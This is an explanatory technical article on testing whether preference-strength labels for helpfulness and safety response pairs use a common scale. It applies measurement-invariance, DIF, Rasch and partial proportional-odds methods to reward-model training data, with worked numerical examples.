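Several ratings of the same pair solve the problem because the gap cancels out. According to the model, the log-odds that a label falls above threshold $t_k$ are $(g - t_k)/s$. Subtracting the log-odds for one threshold from those for another gives

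$$\frac{g - t_1}{s} - \frac{g - t_2}{s} = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{s}$$

Suppose very many raters judge one helpfulness pair with a gap of 1.5. About 75% call the better response at least "slightly better", 57% at least "better", and 29% "much better". The log-odds of these shares are 1.1, 0.3 and −0.9, so they fall by 0.8 and then by 1.2, which are the distances between the thresholds. With the safety thresholds instead, the shares are 75%, 62% and 48%, and the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time. The analyst can find these distances without knowing the gap.

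We can find the missing starting point from the raters who chose the other response. About 13% of all raters call that response at least "slightly better", which gives log-odds of −1.9. Adding this to 1.1 gives −0.8, which is minus twice the "slightly better" threshold, so the threshold is 0.4. The log-odds and the threshold are still in units of noise.

Real datasets have far fewer ratings per pair. HelpSteer2 usually had three to five, and the published labels combine them into one, which hides the disagreement needed for this calculation. Having many pairs can make up for having few ratings on each, but estimating a separate gap for each pair from a few labels tends to exaggerate the differences. An analyst can instead assume that the gaps follow a particular distribution, or let a reward model predict them from the text, so that similar pairs act as rough repeats. The conclusions about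 the thresholds then depend on those assumptions. Differences between raters also count as noise unless the model represents them separately.

### Three meanings of "the same size"

A safety gap and a helpfulness gap can be the same size in different senses. They may be equally easy to detect, so that the same share of raters picks the better response in each case. They may be equally important, so that people would trade one for the other. Or raters may apply the same threshold to both, so that a difference must seem equally large before they call it "much better".

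Comparisons measure how easy a difference is to detect. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer to a history question with neat paragraphs over a jumbled one. In a safety pair, 95% also prefer an answer that gives a safe dose of a painkiller over one that gives a fatal dose. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs a gap of about 3. If the thresholds are also the same, say 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4, raters call the better response "much better" about 65% of the time in both pairs.

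The labels on this scale pass every test of measurement invariance, yet a messy history answer wastes a few minutes and an answer that gives a fatal dose can kill someone. To include this difference in importance in the model, let the importance of a pair be $c$ times its gap, with $c = 1$ for helpfulness and $c = 20$ for safety. The label probabilities don't depend on $c$, so the data would look the same if its value for safety were 1 or 1,000. More labels of the same kind can't reveal $c$, so people would have to make choices that trade safety against helpfulness.

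Important differences can also be hard to detect. If only 60% of raters notice which of two doses is dangerous, the gap is about 0.4, much smaller than the gap for the messy history answer. Fang and colleagues make the related criticism that Bradley-Terry models can represent disagreement between raters only by shrinking the reward gap. A small gap may mean that the difference is trivial, or that it matters a great deal but few people notice it.

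A reward model can be useful even if the gaps between its scores don't measure importance. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and stretching the scores unevenly doesn't change the order. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several responses on a single quality, but deciding how much helpfulness to give up for a safer response depends on the size of the differences.

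Raters in both domains can follow the same rule even when the differences they label aren't equally easy to detect or equally important. If they use the same thresholds but safety raters are twice as noisy, 82% of helpfulness raters will pick the better response when the gap is 1.5, but only 68% of safety raters will. A written rule can also hide differences in importance, as HelpSteer2's definition of "much better" does by covering both a wrong date and a wrong dose.

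Even labels that reflect importance may fail a test for equal thresholds. Suppose the noise is the same in both domains, but each unit of safety gap matters twice as much, and raters account for this by saying "much better" whenever the importance exceeds 2.4. They would then use the label at a perceived difference of 2.4 in helpfulness but 1.2 in safety. The three safety thresholds become 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, so a test that assumes equal noise would suggest that "much better" means less in safety, although it marks the same importance in both domains. Comparing the ratios of the later thresholds to the first wouldn't help, because they are still 3 and 6, as they would be if safety raters used the helpfulness thresholds with twice the noise.

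## How is a common scale tested?

Testing measurement invariance means comparing labels at equal reward gaps, but nobody can observe a reward gap directly. Psychologists have the same problem with ability and depression, and have developed three families of test for it. Factor models infer the unobserved quantity from several answers about the same thing. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) take an estimate of the quantity from another source and compare cases with equal estimates. Rasch models estimate the quantity, each rater's strictness and the thresholds between labels together.

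### Asking several questions about each pair

A multi-group factor model needs more than one answer per pair. Suppose a developer asks raters how much better one response is, how strongly they would recommend it over the other, and how much a user would lose by getting the other one. Each question has ordered answers in both directions. For pair $p$ and question $q$, the model is

$$D_{pq} = \nu_q + \lambda_q g_p + \varepsilon_{pq}$$

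Here $g_p$ is the reward gap. The loading $\lambda_q$ measures how strongly answers to the question follow the gap, the intercept $\nu_q$ is any lean towards one response when the gap is zero, and $\varepsilon_{pq}$ is normally distributed noise. Thresholds divide $D$ into labels, as in the cumulative logit model. The analyst fits the model to both domains at once, then constrains more and more of its parameters to be equal across them.

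| Step | What the analyst makes equal | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the structure: all questions reflect one gap | Raters in one domain are judging more than one quality |
| 2 | Thresholds | The labels divide the scale differently, even after allowing for a different zero and unit |
| 3 | Loadings | One question follows the gap more closely in one domain |
| 4 | Intercepts | Raters in one domain lean towards one side on some question |
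| 5 | Noise | Answers scatter more in one domain |

This order comes from Wu and Estabrook. semTools' *Syntax for measurement equivalence*, the manual page for a tool in the statistical language R, explains why thresholds come first. An ordered answer has no zero or unit of its own. Making one threshold equal across the domains supplies the zero, and making a second equal supplies the unit, which lets the analyst estimate the second domain's intercept and noise, respectively. The analyst can therefore test equality only for the third and later thresholds. *AI literacy for self-regulated learning among pre-service teachers* instead tested loadings before thresholds because its software used that order.

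The number of labels therefore limits what the model can test. Two labels give only one threshold, so thresholds, intercepts and noise can't be tested separately. Three labels give two thresholds, and the analyst has to assume, rather than test, that these are the same in both domains. An analyst who ignored which response won and kept only "slightly better", "better" and "much better" would be in this position. The full HelpSteer scale has six labels and five thresholds, which leaves three constraints to test. Because the thresholds for responses A and B mirror each other, these constraints amount to a single test of whether "much better" starts at the same multiple of the "better" threshold in both domains.

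To judge each step, the analyst compares the model's fit before and after it. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, a set of conference slides, gives two standard methods. One uses the chi-square statistic, which grows as the fit gets worse:

$$\Delta\chi^2 = \chi^2_{\text{constrained}} - \chi^2_{\text{unconstrained}}$$

If the new constraint is true, there is less than a 5% chance of a rise above 3.84. The cutoff is higher when several constraints are added at once. The other method uses the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which the answers are unrelated. Researchers usually reject equality if the CFI falls by more than 0.01. *Assessment of adaptive behavior in people with intellectual disabilities* combined this rule with limits of 0.03 on the change in two other measures of fit. These limits are conventions, and they apply to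 the whole model, so a developer's model could pass even if one label had a noticeably different threshold.

Few developers ask raters more than one question about the strength of a preference. With a single question, the analyst can still test the thresholds if several raters answer it and the dataset keeps each rater's label. The analyst can't test the loadings this way, because labels that follow the gap more closely look the same in the data as labels for pairs whose gaps vary more.

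How many tests in the sequence a dataset must pass depends on its use. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that equal loadings and thresholds are enough to compare groups on the estimated underlying amount, if each question has at least three ordered answers. Comparing the average coded answers also requires equal noise. In the paper's simulations, two groups had the same underlying average, so a test should have reported a difference about 5% of the time, but it reported one up to 19.5% of the time when three of the ten questions had 2.25 times the noise variance in one group. Developers who pool preference-strength labels use the codes themselves, so they need equal noise too. Psychologists often don't check for it either. Of the 31 studies that Tse and colleagues reviewed, 58% didn't get as far as testing it.

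*Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats measurement invariance as a claim about causes. On this view, a failure of invariance in preference labels would mean that the domain affects the label through something other than the reward gap, such as the written guide or the range of cases a rater has seen. The factor model can't identify what that is.

### Comparing pairs with equal gaps

DIF tests are common in education. An examiner takes students of equal ability from two groups and checks whether one group still does better on a particular question. For preference labels, the analyst takes helpfulness and safety pairs with equal gaps and checks whether one domain still gets stronger labels. The usual tool for ordered answers is a logistic regression:

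$$\log\frac{P(Y \ge k)}{P(Y < k)} = \beta g + \gamma d + \delta g d - t_k$$

$Y$ is the label, $k$ is a position on the scale, and $d$ is 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The analyst fits the model without $\gamma$ and $\delta$, then adds $\gamma$, then $\delta$, and uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. A nonzero $\gamma$ means the domain shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every gap, which psychologists call uniform differential item functioning (DIF). A nonzero $\delta$ means the shift depends on the gap, which is non-uniform DIF.

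This regression would miss the most likely problem in comparisons. If safety raters use "much better" more sparingly than helpfulness raters, whichever response they prefer, the threshold for "A much better" moves up and the threshold for "B much better" moves down by the same amount. The regression has only one $\gamma$ for all the thresholds, so the two movements cancel out. Instead, $\gamma$ would detect a tendency of safety raters to favour the response in position A.

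The analyst can avoid this by running a separate regression for each threshold on one side of the scale, such as "A is better or much better" and "A is much better", each with its own $\gamma_k$ and $\delta_k$. A partial proportional-odds model fits these regressions jointly. If the noise is the same in both domains, $\gamma_k$ is how far the safety threshold is below the helpfulness threshold. In the earlier example, the thresholds are 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4 for helpfulness and 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 for safety, so $\gamma_k$ is 0 for "slightly better", 0.2 for "better" and 0.8 for "much better".

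The next table gives the probability of "A much better" for three gaps, assuming the analyst knows the true gaps.

| | Gap 0 | Gap 1.5 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 8% | 29% | 83% |
| Safety, lower thresholds | 17% | 48% | 92% |
| Safety, same thresholds but twice the noise | 23% | 39% | 69% |

Lower thresholds raise the log-odds by 0.8 in every column, which is uniform DIF. Extra noise raises them by 1.2 at a gap of 0 and lowers them by 0.8 at a gap of 4, which is non-uniform DIF.

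In datasets of this size, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 20,000 labels per domain, all at the same gap, a difference between 29% and 30% would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. Analysts therefore also report an effect size, often the increase in a pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well the regression predicts the answers. For a developer, the change in a label's probability at a given gap is easier to interpret. A rise from 29% to 48% would matter in training, but a rise to 30% probably would not.

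### Where the matching gap comes from

If the analyst estimates the gap with a reward model trained on the same strength labels, the model can hide a difference in thresholds. In the example, a safety pair with a true gap of 1.5 gets "much better" 48% of the time. If the reward model applies the helpfulness thresholds to every pair, it can reproduce that share only by giving the safety pair a gap of 2.3. The analyst then compares it with helpfulness pairs with a gap of 2.3, finds the same share of "much better" labels and wrongly concludes that the threshold is the same.

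The winners could expose the mistake. About 82% of raters choose the better response in that safety pair, whereas a gap of 2.3 implies 91%. This suggests a procedure that keeps the strength labels out of the matching:

1. Randomise the order of the responses and keep every rater's label.
2. Divide the raters in each domain into two halves, and give the halves different pairs.
3. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the first half's choices, ignoring how strong they were.
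4. Use that model to calculate the gaps for the second half's pairs.
5. Run the regressions on the second half's labels, for "A at least better" and "A much better" separately.
6. Convert the results into label probabilities at several gaps, then swap the halves and repeat.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, use a similar split to test AI benchmarks for DIF. They divide language models into two halves with no developer in both, use one half to choose benchmark questions, and score the other half on those questions. This kind of split prevents the analyst from mistaking chance patterns in one set of answers for real ones, but it doesn't remove a bias that both halves share. For example, if all safety raters overlook the same danger, the reward model won't penalize it.

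A Bradley-Terry model measures gaps in units of noise, so noisier safety raters will seem to have lower thresholds even if their actual thresholds are the same. The analyst should check whether all the thresholds have shrunk in the same proportion before concluding that one label means something different.

Errors in the estimated gaps can also produce false DIF. Suppose safety gaps are typically larger than helpfulness gaps, and the reward model estimates both with some error. Among pairs with an estimated gap of 1.5, the safety pairs will tend to have larger true gaps, because large gaps are more common in safety. They will then get more "much better" labels even if the thresholds are identical. A developer can reduce this error by collecting many more choices on the pairs used for the test.

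### Separating the rater from the pair

Neither of the tests so far represents individual raters. The many-facet Rasch model does. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to a collection of social media comments in which each annotator answers ten questions about how hateful a comment is. Their equation compares each answer with the one just below it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = h_c - b_q - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

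Here $h_c$ is the hatefulness of comment $c$, $b_q$ is the difficulty of question $q$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving from answer $k-1$ to answer $k$. A more severe rater needs more evidence before giving a higher answer. If $h_c$ is 1.5, $b_q$ is 0.5, $\alpha_j$ is 0.3 and $\tau_k$ is 0.2, the log-odds are 0.5, so the rater is about 1.6 times as likely to give the higher answer as the lower one.

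For preference labels the object is the pair, and with a single question there is no need for $b_q$. A term for the domain takes its place:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A much better})}{P(\text{A better})} = g_p - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \mu_{dk}$$

For labels in favour of B, the sign of $g_p$ changes and the other terms stay the same, so a severe rater avoids strong labels in both directions. The term $\mu_{dk}$ is zero for helpfulness. If it is nonzero for safety, raters apply the corresponding label differently in the two domains after the model accounts for the pair and the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol add similar terms to check whether a rater is unusually severe on one question or towards comments about one group.

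Each $\tau_k$ here marks the point where two neighbouring labels are equally likely. These are not the thresholds of the cumulative logit model, and they can come out in the wrong order. If two neighbouring thresholds do, the label between them is not the most likely one at any gap. The builders of the hate speech collection reduced its question about genocide from five answers to two because the thresholds were out of order. If "better" had this problem in safety data but not in helpfulness data, safety raters would in effect be using a scale with fewer steps.

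The model needs overlap between raters and pairs, including some people who label both domains. If the safety pool labels only safety pairs and the helpfulness pool only helpfulness pairs, an analyst can't tell a strict pool from a strict domain, because adding 0.5 to the severity of every safety rater and subtracting 0.5 from every safety $\mu_{dk}$ leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. The hate speech collection includes 70 reference comments with more than 200 sets of annotations each, which helped put thousands of raters on one scale.

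Rasch analysts also interpret a poor fit differently. A factor analyst can add a parameter for extra noise in the safety labels. In the Rasch tradition, as Sachdeva and Boudol describe it, the model stays fixed and a poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the quality being measured. The model has no term for noise, so an analyst has to use its fit statistics to find erratic raters, whose scattered answers can otherwise distort the thresholds.

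### Choosing what stays fixed

All three families of test require the analyst to assume that something is the same in both groups. In an exam, this is usually a set of questions called anchors. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) use anchors to compare translated AI benchmarks. They tested about 100 language models on questions in up to 11 languages and estimated each question's difficulty in each language. They chose the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as anchors, and used them to put the other languages on the same difficulty scale as English. They then tested the remaining questions for shifts, and traced the instability to particular questions rather than to whole languages.

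Zheng and Yang look for questions that favour one family of language models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of similar overall ability. They start with every question as an anchor, estimate the DIF, keep the half with the least DIF, and repeat, for three rounds in total. Overall rankings on the selected questions stayed close to the originals. But in four of the five benchmarks, many closely ranked models changed places. Among pairs from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% switched order, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random selections of the same size. The fifth benchmark showed no such excess.

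Both methods choose anchors by looking for questions that behave like the others. If translation made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and the change would look like lower model ability in that language. Similarly, if every safety threshold for preference-strength labels rises by the same factor, an analyst who uses one of them as an anchor will find no difference.

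The choice of anchor can determine which label seems to differ between the domains. In the example, the thresholds are 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4 for helpfulness and 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 for safety. An analyst who assumes that "slightly better" means the same in both domains will conclude that safety raters give "much better" too freely. If the analyst instead assumes that "much better" means the same and doesn't require equal noise, the safety thresholds become 0.6, 1.5 and 2.4, and safety raters seem too reluctant to go beyond "slightly better". Both accounts fit the labels equally well. Pairs that both pools have labelled would help, but only if the analyst has independent reason to think that both pools see the same difference in them.

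### Approximate invariance and alignment

Exact equality is unlikely in any large dataset, so researchers have developed methods for scales that are nearly invariant. The oldest, partial invariance, keeps most parameters equal and lets a few differ. Analysts often find the exceptions with a modification index, which estimates how much the fit would improve if they dropped a given constraint. Lai (2021) warns that this search can pick the wrong items and add bias to the comparison.

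Bayesian approximate invariance lets every parameter differ slightly. An analyst might assume, for instance, that the difference between the safety and helpfulness thresholds for each label comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Most differences would then be within 0.2 of zero unless the data strongly supported larger ones.

Cheung lists the alignment method among the ways to find items that aren't invariant. The method first fits a separate model to each group, then shifts and rescales the groups to minimize the total penalty for differences between their parameters. The penalty for each difference grows roughly with its square root, so one large difference adds less to the total than several medium-sized ones.

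To see the effect of this preference in a simplified case, suppose an analyst multiplies the safety thresholds by a common factor to allow for unequal noise. The analyst looks for the factor that brings them closest to the helpfulness thresholds of 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4.

| Factor | Rescaled safety thresholds | Sum of square roots of differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40, 1.00, 1.60 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
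| 1.2 | 0.48, 1.20, 1.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.56, 1.40, 2.24 | 1.25 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.60, 1.50, 2.40 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

With the square-root penalty, the best-fitting factor is 1.2, which makes "much better" the only label that differs between safety and helpfulness. A factor of 1.5 fits almost as well and would make "much better" the only label that agrees. Squared differences, which correspond to a normal distribution of small deviations, give a factor of about 1.4 and spread the disagreement over all three labels. The result for the same data therefore depends on whether the analyst expects a few large differences or many small ones, and three thresholds are too few to show which is right.

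Alignment is better suited to many groups than to just "helpfulness" and "safety", because two groups provide no majority to align with. A developer with separate data for a dozen harm types and several kinds of helpfulness task could check whether most of them agree and a few differ.

### Does a scale have to be invariant?

Many researchers treat invariance as a precondition for any comparison, and Sühr and colleagues call it necessary for valid comparisons between populations. Others consider this requirement excessive. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) criticise its use in international surveys of values, where invariance tests often fail. They argue that these failures have little effect on how a country's average score relates to its other characteristics, such as its politics.

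*Non-invariance?* also attributes many of the failures to arithmetic. In a country where nearly everyone chooses the top answer, the answers have little room to vary together. This lowers the correlations between questions and worsens the fit of the factor model, even if people there understand the questions just as people elsewhere do. The paper concludes that a failed test is not a reliable sign of cultural differences in meaning.

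In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of these arguments are wrong. Their most important objection is that correlations with other national statistics can't establish that scores are comparable between countries, because if the scores aren't comparable, those correlations may not be meaningful either. They give two examples in which ignoring a failure of invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) add that a score can correlate with everything it should and still be biased. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and two co-authors defend the arithmetic argument with a mathematical proof and an example from survey data.

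A more fundamental criticism is that groups can be compared meaningfully without invariance. If the difference between two countries varies across a questionnaire's ten questions, a researcher can still report an average difference. The researcher has to choose how to weight the questions, and using a method such as partial invariance or alignment is a choice to give some of them little or no influence. On this view, no statistical argument shows that one weighting is correct. Dropping a question because it behaves differently may also remove part of what the questionnaire was meant to measure.

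The case for requiring invariance is stronger for pooled feedback than for national averages. A strength label usually comes from one question, so there are no other questions to average over. Developers also use the labels one pair at a time. If a safety pair is coded 3 because its raters have a low threshold, the reward model learns from that 3 as though it came from a helpfulness rater. This is closer to Meredith's hiring example, in which a biased test affects individual applicants, than to a ranking of countries.

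The arithmetic objection only partly applies. It is a good reason not to run an ordinary factor model on codes from −3 to 3, especially if one domain has many labels at the ends of the scale. Models with thresholds represent those ends explicitly, with "much better" covering every perceived difference above the last threshold. They can still give misleading results if the assumed shape of the noise is wrong or if nearly all the labels are at the extremes.

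The critics' case is stronger when a developer only needs the order of responses within one domain. If a safety model ranks refusals and warnings correctly, its "much better" doesn't have to match any other model's. The critics' point about weighting also fully applies, since the labels alone can't determine which threshold should be the anchor.

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons kept out of training, which is similar to testing a common scale against other variables. If those comparisons come from the same pools as the training data, a model that has learned a separate threshold for each domain will predict the labels well, and its score will seem to support pooling. Meuleman and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the test labels are comparable across domains only if the training labels were.

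## How does a partial proportional-odds model let thresholds differ by domain?

The simplest way to bring the domain into the cumulative logit model is to add one number. Let $d$ be 0 for a helpfulness pair and 1 for a safety pair, and measure the reward gap $g$ in units of noise. The log-odds that a label falls above threshold $t_k$ are then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{label above } t_k)}{P(\text{label below } t_k)} = g - t_k + \gamma d$$

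This is a proportional-odds model because the domain shifts the log-odds by the same amount, $\gamma$, at every threshold. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the odds of passing any threshold are about 1.6 times as high for a safety pair as for a helpfulness pair with the same gap.

Peterson and Harrell (1990), in *Partial Proportional Odds Models for Ordinal Response Variables*, relaxed this assumption for some of the variables in a model and kept it for the rest. If the gap keeps a single effect and the domain gets one for each threshold, the right-hand side becomes

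$$g - t_k + \gamma_k d = g - (t_k - \gamma_k d)$$

The second form shows that safety now has its own thresholds, $t_k - \gamma_k$.

Williams (2016), in *Understanding and interpreting generalized ordered logit models*, distinguishes two ways groups can differ when they answer a survey question, such as one about pain. In an index shift, women's thresholds might all be half a point higher than men's, and proportional odds still holds. In a cut-point shift, men and women might have the same thresholds for mild pain but different ones for severe pain, which requires the partial model. Only a cut-point shift makes sense for comparisons between two responses.

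### Why one shift for all thresholds cannot work

A scale might have a middle option, "about the same", with thresholds at 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4 for response A and at −0.4, −1.2 and −2.4 for response B. If $\gamma = 0.5$ is added for safety, raters comparing two equally good safety responses call A at least slightly better 52% of the time and B 29% of the time. These percentages stay the same when the developer swaps the two responses, so raters favour whichever response comes first. $\gamma$ therefore measures a position bias and is unrelated to how large a difference counts as "much better".

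The general argument takes one line. Swapping the responses turns a gap of $g$ into $-g$ and should only reverse the label, so the chance of a label above $t_k$ at $g$ must equal the chance of one below $-t_k$ at $-g$. Writing $\gamma_{-k}$ for the domain's effect at the mirrored threshold, the two log-odds are equal only if

$$g - t_k + \gamma_k d = g - t_k - \gamma_{-k} d, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma_{-k} = -\gamma_k$$

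If a single $\gamma$ applied to all thresholds, it would have to equal its own negative, so it would be zero. A nonzero domain effect therefore has to move the two thresholds in each mirrored pair in opposite directions, either both towards zero or both away from it.

The running example, in which safety raters say "much better" more readily, has this form:

| Boundary between | Helpfulness | Safety | Change |
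|---|---|---|---|
| B much better and B better | −2.4 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| B better and B slightly better | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| B slightly better and about the same | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| About the same and A slightly better | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A slightly better and A better | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| A better and A much better | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

The three changes on A's side (0, −0.2 and −0.8) make up the whole domain effect and determine the rows for B. If safety raters also have a stronger position bias than helpfulness raters, the analyst can add a common $\gamma$ to measure that difference separately.

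In an ordinary proportional-odds regression, these opposite movements can cancel out, as they do in the basic DIF regression. Williams constructs an example in which 1,000 men split evenly among "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". Of 1,000 women, 100 choose each extreme answer and 400 choose each moderate one. The log-odds differences between women and men are 1.10, 0 and −1.10 at the three thresholds. The proportional-odds model averages these to exactly 0 and gives a p-value of 1, which suggests that gender is unrelated to the answers. If the comparison were between domains instead of genders, and the answers measured preference instead of agreement, a developer could wrongly conclude from the same output that raters use the labels identically in both domains.

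### Keeping the strength and dropping the winner

For data like these, Williams suggests that it may make more sense to order the answers by intensity than by direction. A developer could do the same with comparisons by ignoring which response won and modelling only whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. The model could then raise or lower all the thresholds together for a domain without favouring A or B.

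The drawback is that strong labels for one response become indistinguishable from strong labels for the other. With a gap of 1.5 and a top threshold of 2.4, 29% of raters call the better response "much better" and 2% call the worse one "much better". With two equally good responses and a top threshold of 1.7, about 15% of raters call each response "much better". Both pairs produce 31% "much better" labels, but nearly all of those labels favor the same response in the first pair, while they split evenly in the second. Telling whether strong labels come from a large gap or a low threshold therefore requires knowing which response each rater preferred.

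Reducing the scale to "much better" versus everything else loses even more information. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, measured this kind of loss in a medical dataset with 148 patients and a seven-level outcome. Splitting the outcome in two at the best point was equivalent to discarding 44% of the patients when estimating a treatment's effect. Splitting it at the top level would have required 10.6 times as many patients for the same precision. Those figures assume that the treatment has the same effect at every threshold, so they don't apply directly to a domain that shifts only one threshold, but they show how little information a rare top label contains by itself.

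### The Brant test

Brant described the standard check on proportional odds in *Assessing proportionality in the proportional odds model for ordinal logistic regression* (1990). The analyst splits the ordered answers in two at each threshold, fits a separate logistic regression to each split, and tests whether the coefficients differ by more than expected from chance. The seven labels in the table require six regressions. The first predicts whether the label is above "B much better", the next whether it is above "B better", and so on.

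In Williams's example with men and women, the Brant statistic is 179.71 on 2 degrees of freedom, so the test easily detects a difference that the regression coefficient hides. For comparisons, an analyst can improve slightly on the ordinary test, which checks whether six domain coefficients are equal and takes 5 degrees of freedom. Order symmetry leaves only three free coefficients, and these must all be zero if the coefficients at mirrored thresholds are equal. Testing directly whether those three coefficients are zero uses fewer degrees of freedom and has more power.

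Other tests fit the partial model as a whole and compare it with the proportional-odds model. *On testing proportional odds assumptions for proportional odds models* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) compared five tests on simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 people. With four explanatory variables and 200 people, three of the tests rejected proportional odds well over 5% of the time when the assumption was true. The Brant test came closer to 5% in small samples, but an analyst can't compute it if one of the splits separates the groups perfectly. That could happen with a rare harm type for which nobody chose "much better".

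In large samples, standard errors are so small that even trivial departures are statistically significant in the Brant test, as in the DIF regressions. Williams's rule of thumb is that the differences between coefficients of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80 may not be worth discussing, even when they are significant.

Harrell prefers to fit both the proportional-odds model and a more flexible one, compare the probabilities they predict for each answer, and resample the data to see how uncertain the differences are. In the 148-patient dataset, the partial model's probabilities differed from the proportional model's by 2.1 percentage points on average. The proportional model also had the better score on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Harrell also shows that separate coefficients can be misleading in small samples. In ten simulated trials with 210 patients each and a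 true odds ratio of 0.3 at every threshold, the estimates at individual thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 1.00.

A large, reliable difference may still have another cause. Williams analysed whether 2,123 people in Britain thought the government should reduce income differences. Age, gender and satisfaction with the economy all violated proportional odds. When he added political ideology and perceived place in society, only satisfaction with the economy still did, although this may be partly because missing answers shrank the sample. In preference data, the omitted variable could be response length, prompt type or harm type. For example, if safety pairs contain more long responses and raters use strong labels less often when they have a lot to read, the model would attribute the effect of length to safety.

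### Noise, slopes and a taste for extreme labels

The partial model lets each threshold differ between domains by its own amount, but simpler models can produce similar data. If one domain has noisier raters, all its thresholds shrink by the same factor relative to the noise. Williams notes that unequal noise can make a test of proportional odds fail, and that a model with a noise level for each group sometimes fits about as well as the partial model and is easier to justify. A separate slope for safety is needed if the thresholds are equal but safety raters respond less to each unit of the estimated gap, perhaps because the reward model measures safety poorly.

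Tutz and Berger (2020), in *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable*, recommend a location-shift model, which gives each variable two numbers. The first moves all the thresholds together. The second spreads them out from the middle or squeezes them towards it, changing every gap between adjacent thresholds by the same amount. They interpret the second number as a tendency to choose extreme or moderate answers. For comparisons, order symmetry makes the first number zero, and the second has the symmetrical form that a domain effect must have. On a seven-label scale, the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" then move by distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5.

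The next table gives one version of each model for safety. The helpfulness thresholds are 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4, and each unit of gap adds 1 to the log-odds.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Safety thresholds | Effect of one unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 3 | 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 | 1 |
| Location shift | 1 | 0.3, 0.9, 1.9 | 1 |
| Twice the noise | 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Half the slope | 1 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 0.5 |

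Pairs with equally good responses separate the last two models. If only the slope differs between domains, it has no effect when the gap is zero, so raters in both domains call A "much better" 8% of the time. If safety judgments have twice the noise, raters call A "much better" on 23% of the safety pairs. To distinguish a difference in slope or noise from a difference in thresholds, the analyst needs pairs with a wide range of gaps, measured in the same units for both domains. A Bradley-Terry model measures gaps in units of each domain's own noise, so the slopes would look equal even if they differed.

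The number of labels also matters. On the HelpSteer scale, a location shift moves the two positive thresholds in the ratio 1 to 2. If they start at 1 and 2.5, doubling the noise reduces them to 0.5 and 1.25, while a location shift that lowers the "better" threshold by the same amount puts them at 0.5 and 1.5. If the slopes also look equal, the analyst can tell the two apart only by the 0.25 difference in the upper threshold.

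The location-shift model lies between the proportional-odds model and one in which every variable has a separate effect at every threshold, so an analyst can test whether the extra parameters improve the fit. Tutz and Berger did this with a survey of 2,225 people in and around Naples, who rated how safe they felt in the streets on a ten-point scale. Allowing for a tendency towards extreme or moderate answers, as the location-shift model does, improved the fit significantly ($p < 0.0001$). Letting every variable have a separate effect at every threshold added another 63 parameters without significantly improving the fit further ($p = 0.16$).

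For a single comparison between helpfulness and safety, the location-shift model saves at most two parameters, which hardly matters. With a dozen harm types, it needs 12 parameters instead of the 36 for separate thresholds. But its equal steps don't fit every way thresholds can change. If a safety guide redefines only "much better", the thresholds might change by 0, 0 and −0.8, and a location shift would wrongly spread part of that change over the other two labels.

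Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, included this situation in their 162 simulated scenarios. When a treatment affected only the top threshold, a model built for that pattern estimated the effect with almost no bias. In the hardest cases, which had many categories and a large effect, the proportional-odds model's 95% intervals for that threshold almost never contained the true value. With few categories, the choice of model mattered much less. A model that assumed the wrong pattern was also biased, so a developer should choose the pattern from what is known about the guide, before looking at the labels.

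### Thresholds for each rater

Individual raters also have their own habits, and a hierarchical model can represent these alongside the domain. For rater $j$ in domain $d$, the threshold for label $k$ is

$$t_{kdj} = t_k + \Delta_{kd} + v_{kj}$$

$\Delta_{kd}$ is the domain's change, and $v_{kj}$ is the rater's deviation from the average, drawn from a distribution centred on zero. The model pulls the estimated thresholds of a rater with ten labels strongly towards the average, but changes those of a rater with thousands very little. Each rater's thresholds must mirror each other for A and B, as the domain's do, and must stay in order. The analyst can keep them in order by constraining the distances between them to be positive.

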